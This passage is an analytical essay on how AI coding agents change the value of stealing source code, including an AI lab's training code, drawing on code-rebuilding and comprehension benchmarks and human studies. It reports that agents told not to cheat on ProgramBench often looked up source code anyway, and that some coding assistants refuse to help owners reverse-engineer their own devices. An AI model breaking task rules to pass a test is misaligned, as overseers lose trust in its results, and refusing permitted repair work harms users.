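The thief also has to pay for the theft itself, in bribes, hackers' time and the risk of prosecution. If all that is worth 15 person-months, the theft brought a net gain of 45 before assistants and brings a loss of 3 afterwards. (AI may make breaking in cheaper too, which would offset some of this.)

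Assistants may help more with using stolen code than with writing new code. If they cut the work of using stolen code from 40 person-months to 4, and the work of writing new code from 100 to 50, theft would save 46 person-months. But theft can never save more work than building the software would take. Once assistants reduce that to 20 person-months, theft can save at most 20, even if using the stolen code takes no work at all. This is the best argument for the view, because it holds however much assistants help thieves.

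A weakness of this view is that a person-month is worth more when programmers get more done. With assistants, 12 person-months produce as much software as 60 did before, so a rival with plenty of other things to build gains as much from the theft as before. The same was true of the earlier rival who was 30 years behind, because theft saved fewer years after the speed-up but each year contained ten times as much progress. The code does become less worth stealing for a thief who wants one particular product and has no other use for the programmers, or who faces a fixed deterrent such as the risk of prison.

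### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

*MirrorCode* tests how easily AI agents can now build software by having them rebuild entire programs without seeing the source code. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, developed it with METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. The 25 command-line programs include Unix utilities, bioinformatics tools, programming language interpreters, and cryptography and compression software.

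The agent can run the original program with any input and see the output, but it can't inspect the program itself. It also gets the documentation and some example tests, which it can use to score its work as it goes. It has no internet access. Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, and Epoch AI withholds about 34% of them on average, so an agent that only stored the answers to the visible tests would fail. The agent solves a task only if its program reproduces the original's output exactly on every test. Scoring takes place in a separate environment without the original, which stops an agent from submitting a program that secretly calls it.

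Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, rebuilt gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees, with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The work took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI believes a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, which would cost $12,000 to $102,000 at 40 hours a week and $150 an hour. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, just short of the strict standard for a solved task. If gotree's source were secret but anyone could buy a copy of the program, stealing the source would save a rival little more than $251.

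According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate, 56%, when the benchmark came out in June 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 44% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 32%. Even failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

Those rates are averages over many attempts. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, a newsletter about AI research, quotes the benchmark's paper as reporting at least one perfect run for 17 of the 25 programs and a score above 99% for four more. The paper also counts pkl, Apple's 61,000-line configuration language, among the programs that Opus 4.7 rebuilt. But The Decoder reports that no model solved any of the largest tasks. The accounts may differ because one counts near-perfect versions, like those of gotree, as successes.

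The agents struggled most with ruff, which checks and formats Python code, and also had trouble with a mathematics package and an email authentication library. One of the largest tasks took 19 days of unattended work and cost $2,600. So the claim quoted earlier, that an agent can rebuild a program's logic overnight from its tests, is about right for gotree but not for the biggest programs.

The June scores probably understate what agents can do now. Newer models have overtaken all three of the June leaders. Epoch AI's current leaderboard also leaves out the small programs and allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt, so its scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. But Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither of the top two models on Epoch AI's general index met the institute's standard for an employee on real tasks from its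 own work. Success at rebuilding programs, where an agent can check every line of output, may not carry over to work that is harder to check.

Memorization is another reason for caution, because the programs are open source and the models may have seen the code in training. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorization in Epoch AI's screening, and failed to rebuild others that did show signs of it. Epoch AI expects the results to hold for unseen codebases but can't rule out that memorization helped, because a model may have learned how a program works without being able to recite its text.

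A reader commenting on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) objected that most of the programs are collections of standard functions, which an agent can write one at a time. If so, the results would be less relevant to systems whose parts depend heavily on one another. The objection seems fair for a toolkit of 40 commands, but less fair for a whole configuration language.

### Why another benchmark found so little success

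A similar test gave much worse results. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) had agents try to rebuild 200 programs, from small utilities to the SQLite database and the video software FFmpeg. None of the nine models fully rebuilt any of them. The best was again Opus 4.7, which passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. On the *ProgramBench* leaderboard for 11 May 2026, GPT-5.5 fully rebuilt one program (0.5%) and came close on another 13.5%.

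Much of the gap is probably due to a difference in spending. Yang and colleagues stopped each run after six hours, and Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 per program, compared with $251 for gotree. They also hid all the tests, while an agent on MirrorCode can see about two-thirds of the tests. A company that publishes a thorough test suite may therefore be making its product much easier to copy.

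One of the paper's side experiments suggests that source code is still worth having. Four models were given internet access and told not to cheat. For three of them, a panel of AI judges flagged cheating on 20 to 36% of the programs, mostly because the agent had looked up the source code. The judges often disagreed, so the exact rates are doubtful. Still, agents often took the source when they could get it, presumably because that was easier than working it out from the program's behaviour.

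The agents also tended to put their code into a few large files with long functions, unlike the human-written originals. This may not matter to a rival who only wants to use the program, but one who wants to develop it further could find the rebuilt code harder to work with than a stolen copy of the original, at least if people have to read it.

### Rebuilding from the program itself

Many companies ship the program itself to customers as machine code, which gives outsiders more to study than its behaviour. Decompiling turns machine code back into something a programmer can read and edit, but it used to take so much skilled labour that few people tried it on large programs. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that a company can no longer assume that withholding the source will keep outsiders from understanding its product. It cites OpenAI's results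 on SRE-Bench, a set of reverse-engineering challenges. GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88.0% of them on the first attempt, compared with 55.9% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The challenges come from private programs, so memorization is less of a concern than on MirrorCode.

The best-documented case of 2026 is the decompilation of a popular video game, a shooter. Heumann (2026), in *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, describes working on it for three months with AI agents and a group of volunteers to produce an accurate, stable copy with all the original's features. Heumann doesn't name the game, but Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies it as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*, from 2009, and reports that 83% of the functions now match the original byte for byte. A shipped game is an excellent reference to test against, because an agent can compile its version of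 a function and compare the result with the original. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) lists similar efforts on the games *GoldenEye* and *Halo*, on Photoshop and on banks' mainframe software.

Building the shooter took more than 500 billion tokens, over 50 times what Epoch AI's leaderboard allows for one attempt. At an assumed average price of $0.50 per million tokens, they would cost about $250,000. That is cheap for a copy of a major game, but someone who had stolen the source code would have avoided nearly all of that cost, so theft still saves a lot of money for a product of this size.

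Rebuilding also has legal risks. Heumann removed two earlier posts about the project and blames "corporate America". Another obstacle is that Claude Code and Codex have begun refusing to help people reverse-engineer devices they own, according to Linford (2026) in *Claude and Codex refusals reshape who can repair devices*. Users of open-weight models can avoid such refusals. The refusals may also do little to stop a thief, because a request to explain ordinary source code doesn't look like reverse engineering. If so, they make rebuilding harder and leave theft about as easy as before, which counts against the third view.

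### Code that outsiders can't observe

Clark sees MirrorCode as a sign that very capable agents may be able to copy whatever they can interact with, even without seeing how it works inside. This is plausible for a command-line tool or a game, but much less so for training code, which runs only on the owner's machines. The public sees only the resulting model.

An agent rebuilding gotree can run the original a thousand times, changing one thing each time and learning from each run. To study training code this way, it would have to change a setting on the owner's machines and wait for them to train another model. A rival can copy some of the finished model's behaviour by asking it questions and training its own model on the answers. But the rival can't tell from the answers which documents the owner filtered out, what settings the owner used or which experiments failed.

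Cheap programming can't replace such results, because most of their cost was computing. At $150 an hour and 160 hours a month, a person-month costs $24,000, so the 60 person-months that theft saved in the earlier example are worth $1.44 million. Suppose the code also records choices that took $10 million of test runs to find, and that a thief can confirm them for $1million. Theft then saves another $9 million, for a total of $10.44 million. If assistants cut the labour saving to 12 person-months, or $288,000, theft still saves about $9.29 million. An 80% fall in the labour saving therefore reduces the total by 11%.

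The example assumes that a rival without the code would have to repeat all the experiments, but it wouldn't if somebody else had published the answer. *Replicating ML Papers with Agents* describes 12 attempts by a coding agent to reproduce four machine-learning papers from their own materials. The agent matched all 158 results it set out to reproduce, though numerical accuracy varied between attempts. Four papers is a small sample, but the results suggest that agents can turn published methods into working code cheaply. Stealing a method is worth much less once a good paper describes it. But laboratories keep their most valuable methods secret, so an agent would have no paper to work from.

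An AI laboratory's codebase contains both kinds of code. Much of it launches jobs, moves files, displays results or serves customers, and a rival's agents could write most of that from public examples. Products built on top, such as chat applications and coding agents, can also be observed. The costly discoveries are in the data filters, training methods and settings, and some take up only a few lines. The third view could therefore be right about most of the lines in the codebase but wrong about most of its value. In the example, the experiments account for 86% of what theft saves before assistants and 97% afterwards. A rival whose agents can write everything else has more reason to target the few files containing those discoveries than to copy the whole repository.

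## How well models understand large codebases they have not seen

A thief who wants only the few valuable files still has to recognise them among thousands of others, which takes some understanding of the whole codebase. Researchers test this ability by asking models questions about a repository, or by having agents change the code and checking the result. Most of these tests use open-source code that the models may have read in training. A stolen private codebase is new to them, so scores on these tests may overstate how much the models would help a thief.

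### How a question-answering test works

*SWE-QA* (Peng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 720 questions about 15 open-source Python repositories. One is about a test function that checks whether web software can handle visits to shop.example.com and blog.example.com with different parts of the code. The model has to trace the chain of dependencies involved, through the configuration, the registration of addresses and the handling of a request.

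The test function alone is unlikely to contain the answer. An agent would have to find where the software reads the site's name from its settings, where it records which function handles which address, and where it matches an incoming request against those records. It would then have to explain how each step depends on the one before. The average question in SWE-QA involves about nine functions in three files, and 78% of the questions require more than one file.

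To find out what developers want to know, the team used a model to extract 127,415 questions from problem reports on GitHub, a site that hosts open-source projects. Two annotators sorted a sample of 1,000 questions into 12 types, such as questions about where a feature is located or why the developers chose a design. The team wrote question templates for each type, had a model fill them in with names from each repository, and kept the good questions. A model drafted the reference answers from the code, and experienced developers checked and corrected them.

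Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades each answer against the reference, awarding up to 20 points each for correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and reasoning. A wrong answer can therefore still get many points for clarity and relevance. GPT-5.1 scored 61.4 out of 100 without seeing the repository, with 16.9 points for clarity but only 9.6 for correctness. When it could explore the files through an agent harness called OpenHands, it scored 70.8, the highest in the test, but its correctness score rose only to 12.3.

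*RepoProbe* (Yang, Wu et al., 2026) uses checklists instead. Its 500 questions come from GitHub's discussion pages, where people ask a project's developers for help, and each has an answer that a developer or the person asking accepted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 breaks that answer into one to four facts, worth nine points in total, and the tenth point is for clarity. The grading model must write its reasons before it chooses from a fixed set of scores. In a comparison of the two methods, GPT-5.2 scored 91.3% with general ratings and 76.3% with checklists. Repeated gradings varied about half as much with checklists. A score of 70 on SWE-QA may therefore reflect no more understanding than a score of 60 on RepoProbe.

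### How well the models did

RepoProbe's 50 repositories average about 1,200 files and 380,000 lines of code. Yang and colleagues tested 20 models, all running in Claude Code. GPT-5.2 scored highest at 62.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 62.1%. Opus 4.6 answered perfectly most often, but on only 27.5% of the questions. The best open-weight model, GLM-5, scored 54.8%, so a thief who used it to keep the stolen files away from AI companies would be using a model that scored about eight points below GPT-5.2.

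Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have come out since and would probably do better. Newer models didn't always score higher on RepoProbe, though, since GPT-5.4 got 60.4%, slightly below GPT-5.2. SWE-QA tested six older models. The newest was GPT-5.1, and the open-weight GLM-4.6 nearly matched it with a score of 70.2.

A partly correct answer can save a thief hours of reading, but the thief may not know which part is correct. On RepoProbe, GPT-5.4 earned 85.6% of the points for clarity but only 57.6% for facts. A thief can't check a doubtful answer with the code's author, as an employee could, and has to test it instead.

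Suppose a port depends on five facts about the code, and an agent gets each one right 80% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets all five right 33% of the time. Mistakes matter little if a quick test exposes each one and the agent can try again, but they matter much more for training code, where the test may be a run that costs thousands of dollars.

### Where the answers go wrong

Yang and colleagues used a model to sort poor answers from three leading models by cause. On average, the agent had found the right code but misread it in 33% of these answers, and 28% were vague or incomplete. Another 19% missed relevant files, and 16% proposed new code when the question called for an explanation. Only about 4% referred to things that didn't exist. Better searching would therefore fix a minority of the failures.

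One question came from a user of the adk-python library, which crashed on their Windows machine when it tried to create a symbolic link, a file that points to another file. The user asked whether the developers could add a setting for where to save the logs. GPT-5.2 produced a plausible plan for adding one, but the setting would not have helped, because the library would still have tried to create the link without the necessary permission. The maintainer's solution was to copy the file instead of linking to it.

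A thief's engineers are likely to ask many questions that rest on a mistaken assumption, like this one, because they don't know the code well. Someone who had written the code would notice the mistake, but GPT-5.2's answer relied on it and would have added work without stopping the crash. A thief can reduce this risk by describing the problem to the agent without proposing a solution.

Models also have difficulty with questions that require tracing connections across files. The six models Peng and colleagues tested averaged 61.8 on questions about a system's architecture, their lowest score on any question type, and only 65.1 on questions about where data goes or what controls a step. The relevant logic is often spread over several files, with no comment that describes all of it, and a mistake at one step can make the later steps wrong.

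On RepoProbe, however, architecture questions were no harder than others. The 20 models averaged 53.8% on them, 52.3% on questions about what the software does, and 51.2% on questions about code details. Peng and colleagues generated their questions from the connections between pieces of code, which may have made their architecture questions more intricate than those users ask.

Neither test shows whether an agent understands a whole system. Each question covers a small part, so an agent could answer several correctly while misjudging how the parts fit together. In a stolen training codebase, for example, it might explain the data filter correctly but miss a separate program that changes the filter's output before training starts.

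The models did best on SWE-QA's questions about the reasons for a design, averaging 71.5. However, Peng and colleagues discarded questions that they couldn't answer from the code and its documentation, and Yang and colleagues kept only questions with enough evidence in the repository or the question itself. Both tests therefore leave out reasons that only the developers remember. The scores indicate how well a model explains the reasons that the files reveal, so they are compatible with the view that other reasons are missing.

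### When the model remembers the answer

A model that has seen a question and its answer in training may repeat the answer without understanding the code. In *Beyond Code Snippets*, Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much this memorisation contributes to scores. They built StackRepoQA, a set of 1,318 questions and accepted answers from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, matched to 134 open-source Java projects. They then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both from 2024, on 482 of the questions, covering 49 projects. Models graded the answers from 1 to 10.

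The models first answered without access to the code. Claude averaged 6.59 on questions posted before its training data ended and 5.44 on later ones. GPT-4o's average fell from 6.97 to 5.97. Some of the models' answers repeated the accepted answer almost word for word, including its technical terms.

Access to the code didn't make up for the lack of memorised answers. When Claude could search the files and a map of the connections between them, its average on the later questions rose only from 5.44 to 5.68, compared with 7.00 on the earlier questions. GPT-4o did worse with these tools than without them. Current agents are far better at exploring a repository than these two models were, so a thief today should gain much more from the files. But the drop on later questions suggests that any high score on public code may partly reflect memorised answers.

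The size of the drop for stolen code is hard to estimate. The later Stack Overflow questions were new to the models, but most of the projects had been public for years, and the models had probably been trained on a lot of text about them. A private codebase would be less familiar, so the drop could be larger. But the later questions may have been harder, in which case memorisation accounts for only part of the drop.

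Other tests offer weaker evidence. Peng and colleagues took three of their 15 repositories from a newer collection that models were less likely to have seen. The average score was 65.0 on these three and 68.6 on the other 12, although the hardest repository, pylint, came from the older group. Yang and colleagues used only projects that began in 2024 or later for RepoProbe, but models from late 2025 and 2026 may have seen many of those too.

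Parts of a stolen codebase will be familiar to a model, because private training code usually relies on public libraries such as PyTorch. The model can use what it learned about those libraries to work out what the surrounding code does. It has no such help with a method that the owner invented and never published, which may be the part the thief wants most.

### Public and private code compared

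Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* includes tasks from open-source and private code. An agent receives a repository and a description of a bug or a missing feature. It succeeds if its changes make the new tests pass without breaking the old ones. The reference solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files.

The public set has 731 tasks from open-source repositories whose licences discourage companies from training on the code. The private set has 276 tasks from 18 codebases owned by startups that partnered with Scale. The private code is the closest in these tests to what a thief would have. In 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% of the public tasks and 17.8% of the private ones, while GPT-5 solved 23.1% and 14.9%.

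Later models do much better on both sets. Morph, a vendor of AI coding tools, published a copy of Scale's private results from 14 September 2026, and Wombatech has an earlier copy. The table compares three leading models, all run with the same harness.

| Model | Public tasks solved | Private tasks solved | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |
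| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |

These models' scores on private code were between 73% and 91% of their scores on public code. The private scores have margins of error of up to about six points, so chance could explain the drop for Opus 4.6 but not the one for GPT-5.4.

Some larger gaps in the two copies are misleading. Morph lists GPT-5 at 41.8% on the public tasks and 14.9% on the private ones, a difference of almost 27 points. But the private score is from 2025, when GPT-5 scored only 23.1% on the public tasks. Scale's newer public runs had no spending limit and allowed up to 250 steps, while its runs with a spending limit stopped after 50. A fair comparison uses the two 2025 scores, which differ by about 8 points. Different settings may also explain part of Claude Opus 4.5's drop from 45.9% to 23.4%, the largest that Wombatech found among the top ten.

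The remaining gap may be due to memorisation, but the startups' code may also have worse documentation, or the tasks may be harder. A thief faces the same difficulty whatever the cause, but the cause affects what can be done about it. Better notes, such as those Lopopolo's team wrote for its agents, could narrow the gap if poor documentation causes it, but would help less if the model had solved the public tasks from memory.

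The public scores also have problems. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that scores on that older test increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but Hanks's *SWE-bench Pro* reports that OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after an audit of the public tasks. Hanks also attributes part of the rise in scores to causes other than better models. GPT-5's score, for example, rose from 23.1% to 41.8% with no change of model.

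Suppose a thief's engineer needs eight hours to make a change without help. With an agent, the engineer spends one hour checking the result and, if the agent has failed, another eight doing the work by hand. At GPT-5.4's public success rate, a change takes 4.3 hours on average, a saving of 3.7 hours. At its private rate, a change takes 5.5 hours, a saving of 2.5. By this rough calculation, the thief keeps about two-thirds of the benefit even with the model that has the largest drop in the table.

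Stronger models than these exist. Wombatech lists developer-reported public scores of 80.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, but these aren't comparable with Scale's figures because developers choose their own settings. Neither model is among the top four in the September copy of the private results. If Fable 5 kept the same share of its public score as the three models in the table did, it would solve 59% to 73% of the private tasks.

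### Standards that nobody wrote down

The people who maintain a project may reject a code change even if it passes every test. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures whether maintainers would accept an agent's change into their codebase. Lu and colleagues work at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. They recruited more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects, who spent over 40 hours on each task and turned their judgment into grading criteria.

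The agent sees a short description of the task and some general guidelines on testing and style, but not the criteria. Some criteria are blocking, meaning a maintainer would refuse any change that failed one, and such a change scores zero. Any other change is scored on the number and weight of the criteria it meets.

In one task, the agent had to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines directly to the same output. The program behaved correctly, but if somebody later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer had made this a blocking criterion, so the model's solution failed.

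Such a flaw matters mainly to a thief who plans to keep developing the system, as each shortcut makes later changes riskier.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the second version of the test, has more criteria that would matter to almost any thief. It places more weight on thoroughness, which covers requirements that an agent should be able to infer from the task and the code. For instance, if the description mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a related part of the code, the agent should fix both. This version draws on 55% more repositories and has 43% more blocking criteria. Compared with version 1.1, its codebases are 25% larger on average, and its reference solutions change 67% more files.

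Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score in October 2026, with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra later that month. A change that maintainers would accept can still lose points for minor faults, so the share of Fable 5.2's changes that met every blocking criterion must be at least 49.1% and is probably higher.

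The choice of model matters more on the new version than on the old one. On version 1.1, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 44.2%, about ten points behind Opus 5.5. On version 2.0 it scored 17.7%, almost 28 points behind. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 43.9% to 19.3%. Cognition concludes that open-source models have much room to improve. A thief who relies on such a model may get adequate help with small, well-described changes but much worse help with larger ones that depend on unstated requirements. The results don't show how much of the drop in scores comes from the unstated requirements and how much from the larger tasks.

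FrontierCode may make unwritten standards look easier to infer than they would be in stolen code. Cognition keeps the first version's tasks secret, but the projects are public, and the models may have been trained on years of the maintainers' comments on other people's changes. A model would not have been trained on a private team's comments. If those comments are stored outside the repository, the thief may not have them, and the model would have to infer the standards from the code and its history.

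The criteria also include only what the maintainers managed to put into words. Writing them took more than 40 hours per task, even with experts who knew their projects well, so few owners are likely to do it for a whole codebase.

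## How fast people learn an unfamiliar codebase with an assistant

Unlike benchmarks such as RepoProbe and FrontierCode, experiments with programmers include the engineer who decides what to ask an agent, whether to believe its answer and what to change next. Several study "brownfield" work, which means adding to code that somebody else wrote. They measure how much of a task people finish and, in most cases, how well they can explain the code afterwards. People with an assistant usually finish more, but none of the experiments found that they understood the code better.

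### Adding features to someone else's code

Shihab, Hundhausen and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness*, gave ten undergraduates an unfamiliar web application of 3,818 lines. Each student had up to 30 minutes to add a feature without AI, then up to 30 minutes to add a very similar one with GitHub Copilot, an assistant built into the code editor. With Copilot, they finished the first part of the feature in about 14 minutes instead of 21 (35% less time) and passed an average of 6.3 of the 13 tests instead of 4.2. Nobody tested their comprehension, but in interviews students worried that they didn't know how or why Copilot's suggestions worked.

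Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, repeated the experiment with 15 graduate students and added a comprehension test. Copilot cut the time for the first part by 51%, from about 21 minutes to 11, and raised the average number of tests passed from 4.2 to 7.2. After each feature, the students answered eight questions about the code, such as which function to check for a certain bug or what removing a certain block would do. They averaged 52% without Copilot and 48% with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. One student passed all 13 tests with Copilot but got only about a third of the comprehension points.

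In both experiments, every student worked without Copilot first, so practice with the application may exaggerate the gain in speed. Practice could also have raised their comprehension scores, so the lack of any rise is slightly worse for Copilot than it looks. A thief could still benefit, because the students got more done with Copilot and understood about as much as before. However, a sample of 15 is too small to rule out a moderate change in comprehension in either direction.

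The undergraduates' instructions also named the files they would need to edit. A thief has to find the relevant files, and this experiment did not measure how much an assistant helps with finding them.

Anderson, Vaz Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT: Friend or Foe When Comprehending and Changing Unfamiliar Code*, used a larger codebase of 35,000 lines, though they too pointed people to the relevant files. Ten advanced students, with an average of two and a half years in industry, had to repair a user registration feature that involved five files. The researchers randomly assigned five students to use ChatGPT and limited the other five to ordinary web searches. Three students with ChatGPT succeeded, compared with one without it.

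That is weak evidence of a benefit. If ChatGPT made no difference and the same four people would have succeeded anyway, a random draw would still put at least three of them in the ChatGPT group 26% of the time. The fastest person, who finished in 29 minutes, had no AI and began by trying out the application and tracing how a registration passed through the code before changing anything.

The researchers also rated each person's understanding from a sketch of the system and a set of questions. Both people with high ratings succeeded, and both with low ratings failed. Among the six in the middle, two of the three with ChatGPT succeeded, and none of the three without it did. The sample is tiny, but the results suggest that an assistant may reduce how much a person needs to understand to make a change. That could help a thief even if the assistant doesn't speed up learning.

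ChatGPT also misled one participant by placing a piece of code in the wrong layer of the system and recommending calling it directly. The participant did so and considered that part finished. When an error appeared later, the participant spent an hour asking ChatGPT about it in different ways, but every question rested on the same misunderstanding. ChatGPT didn't remove the need to study the code either, since both groups spent about two-thirds of their time trying to understand it.

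All three experiments used tools that are now old. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) describes a laboratory study closer to a thief's situation. Ten experienced developers spent up to two and a quarter hours adding a feature to a closed-source golf application of about 67,000 lines, using Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.6. But all ten had the assistant, so the study has no unaided group for comparison.

### What people learn while an assistant does the work

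In January 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on learning a new programming library, a common part of onboarding (Shen and Tamkin, 2026, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*). The participants were 52 mostly junior software engineers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The engineers had 35 minutes for two small tasks. Half of them could use an assistant that saw their code and would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

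The engineers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The gap was largest on questions about debugging. The assistant group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, which used up much of the time it saved.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the engineers by how they had used the assistant.

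| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

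The seven people who asked only about concepts learned about as much as those without AI, and took about 22 minutes instead of 25. If a thief's engineers did the same, they might save an eighth of their learning time. But the engineers in the experiment chose their own approach, and the more capable or curious ones may have preferred to ask about concepts.

The model probably knew Trio, a public library, better than it would know a private system, so an assistant might help less with stolen code. However, people without the assistant could learn Trio from written instructions and examples. A stolen codebase may have no such material, which would make an assistant's explanations more useful.

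*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) examined what people know about code an agent has just written for them. In the study, 54 computer science students built a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their files, and the rest used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples. The agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they were worse at recognizing code from their own game. When shown two snippets that did the same thing, they picked the one from their game 59% of the time, compared with 96% for the chatbot users and 50% for guessing. Both groups were about equally good at predicting how a change to the code would affect the game.

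The students then added more features to their games, this time with only the chatbot. Those who had used the agent started with better code but did not score significantly higher. In a statistical model of the results, the better starting code raised their scores by about 18 percentage points, and their weaker comprehension lowered them by about 20. This isn't proof that comprehension caused the loss, which may also reflect other differences between the students.

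A thief's engineers would keep their agent, so this part of the experiment shows what could happen when the agent gets stuck. They might at least know beforehand that they don't understand the code well, because the students' ratings of their own understanding matched their test scores fairly well.

Asking for explanations did not clearly help these students. The six agent users who asked it to explain the code averaged 64% on the comprehension questions, about the same as those who pasted in the requirements. Among the graduate students using Copilot, going back to the code was a better predictor of comprehension. Those with higher comprehension looked at code after writing it an average of 10.8 times, compared with 2.3 times for the rest. Here too, the stronger students may simply have been more careful.

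In all these experiments, people were trying to finish a task. Ten of the 15 graduate students said Copilot hadn't helped them understand the application, but several also said they had used it to produce code rather than explain it. An engineer with three weeks to learn a stolen system and a current agent as a tutor might do much better, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Developers who already knew their code

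The best-known experiment on AI and programming speed found that AI slowed developers down. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR studied 16 experienced developers working on their own mature projects and randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. The tools dated from the first half of 2025, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest.

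Even then, it was weak evidence about thieves, because the developers knew their code well and could learn little about it from an assistant. A thief's engineer starts without that knowledge and has much more to gain from a correct explanation.

The comparison does matter for author-dependence, which falls when a tool helps strangers more than insiders. Suppose a task takes a stranger 20 hours and an insider 5. If an assistant halves the stranger's time, as Copilot did for the graduate students, and slows the insider by 19%, the stranger takes 10 hours and the insider about 6, so the gap shrinks from 15 hours to about 4. The percentages come from very different tasks and people, so the example shows only the direction of the effect, not its size.

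Newer tools probably help insiders too. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time, AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, though both margins of error included zero. If the insider in the example saves 18%, the gap is about 6 hours instead of 4.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others didn't want to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

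The first experiment had the same problem to some extent. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they had held back important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI.

METR (2026) turned to a survey in May, but warned that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. It has also considered giving developers fixed tasks. The results would be far more relevant to stolen codebases if those tasks involved unfamiliar code.

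### New employees

DX, which sells software for tracking developers' productivity, measures onboarding by counting the days between a new employee's start and their tenth merged pull request. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it is merged into the codebase. In DX's *AI cuts developer onboarding time in half*, which covers six multinational companies, new employees who used AI daily took 49 days, and those who didn't use it took 91. DX's *Developer ramp-up time continues to accelerate with AI* reports a further fall, based on data from 400 companies between October 2025 and February 2026.

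DX has a commercial interest in the subject. Atlassian advertises a DX product that shows managers how their developers use AI and helps them judge whether AI is worth the money.

The daily AI users and the people without AI may also have differed from the start. Suppose AI had no effect, and that quick learners took 40 days and slow learners 100. The daily AI users would average 49 days if 85% of them were quick learners, and the people without AI would average 91 days if only 15% of them were. The groups are unlikely to have differed that much, but a smaller difference could explain part of the gap. The daily users may also have joined teams with simpler code or smaller changes.

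A new employee can merge ten changes without learning the system, because an agent can write all ten. DX cautions that the measure doesn't show the quality of the changes, the rework they cause or how deeply the employee understands the code. The number of changes a person merges is somewhat related to experience, though. DX's *Does tenure change how developers benefit from AI tools?*, which covers 16,301 developers, found that among those who don't use AI, developers who joined before 2024 merge more changes per week than recent hires.

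New employees can also get help from colleagues. According to DX, they ask the AI about the codebase and have it draft changes, which senior engineers can then review. An engineer working for a thief can use the AI in the same way but can't get that review. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a survey of research on programming with AI, suggests that review has become a larger part of the work. It cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, another company that sells such measurements. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than output.

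More generally, Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that such records show what people do with AI, but not whether those people become better able to do the work alone.

### Whether a thief needs someone who understands the code

Assistants make people faster without teaching them more, but a thief often needs only code that works. Suppose a rival laboratory wants one data filter from a stolen codebase. An agent extracts it, and an engineer checks that it removes the right documents from a sample. The engineer doesn't need to understand the rest of the codebase or remember the filter's details a week later.

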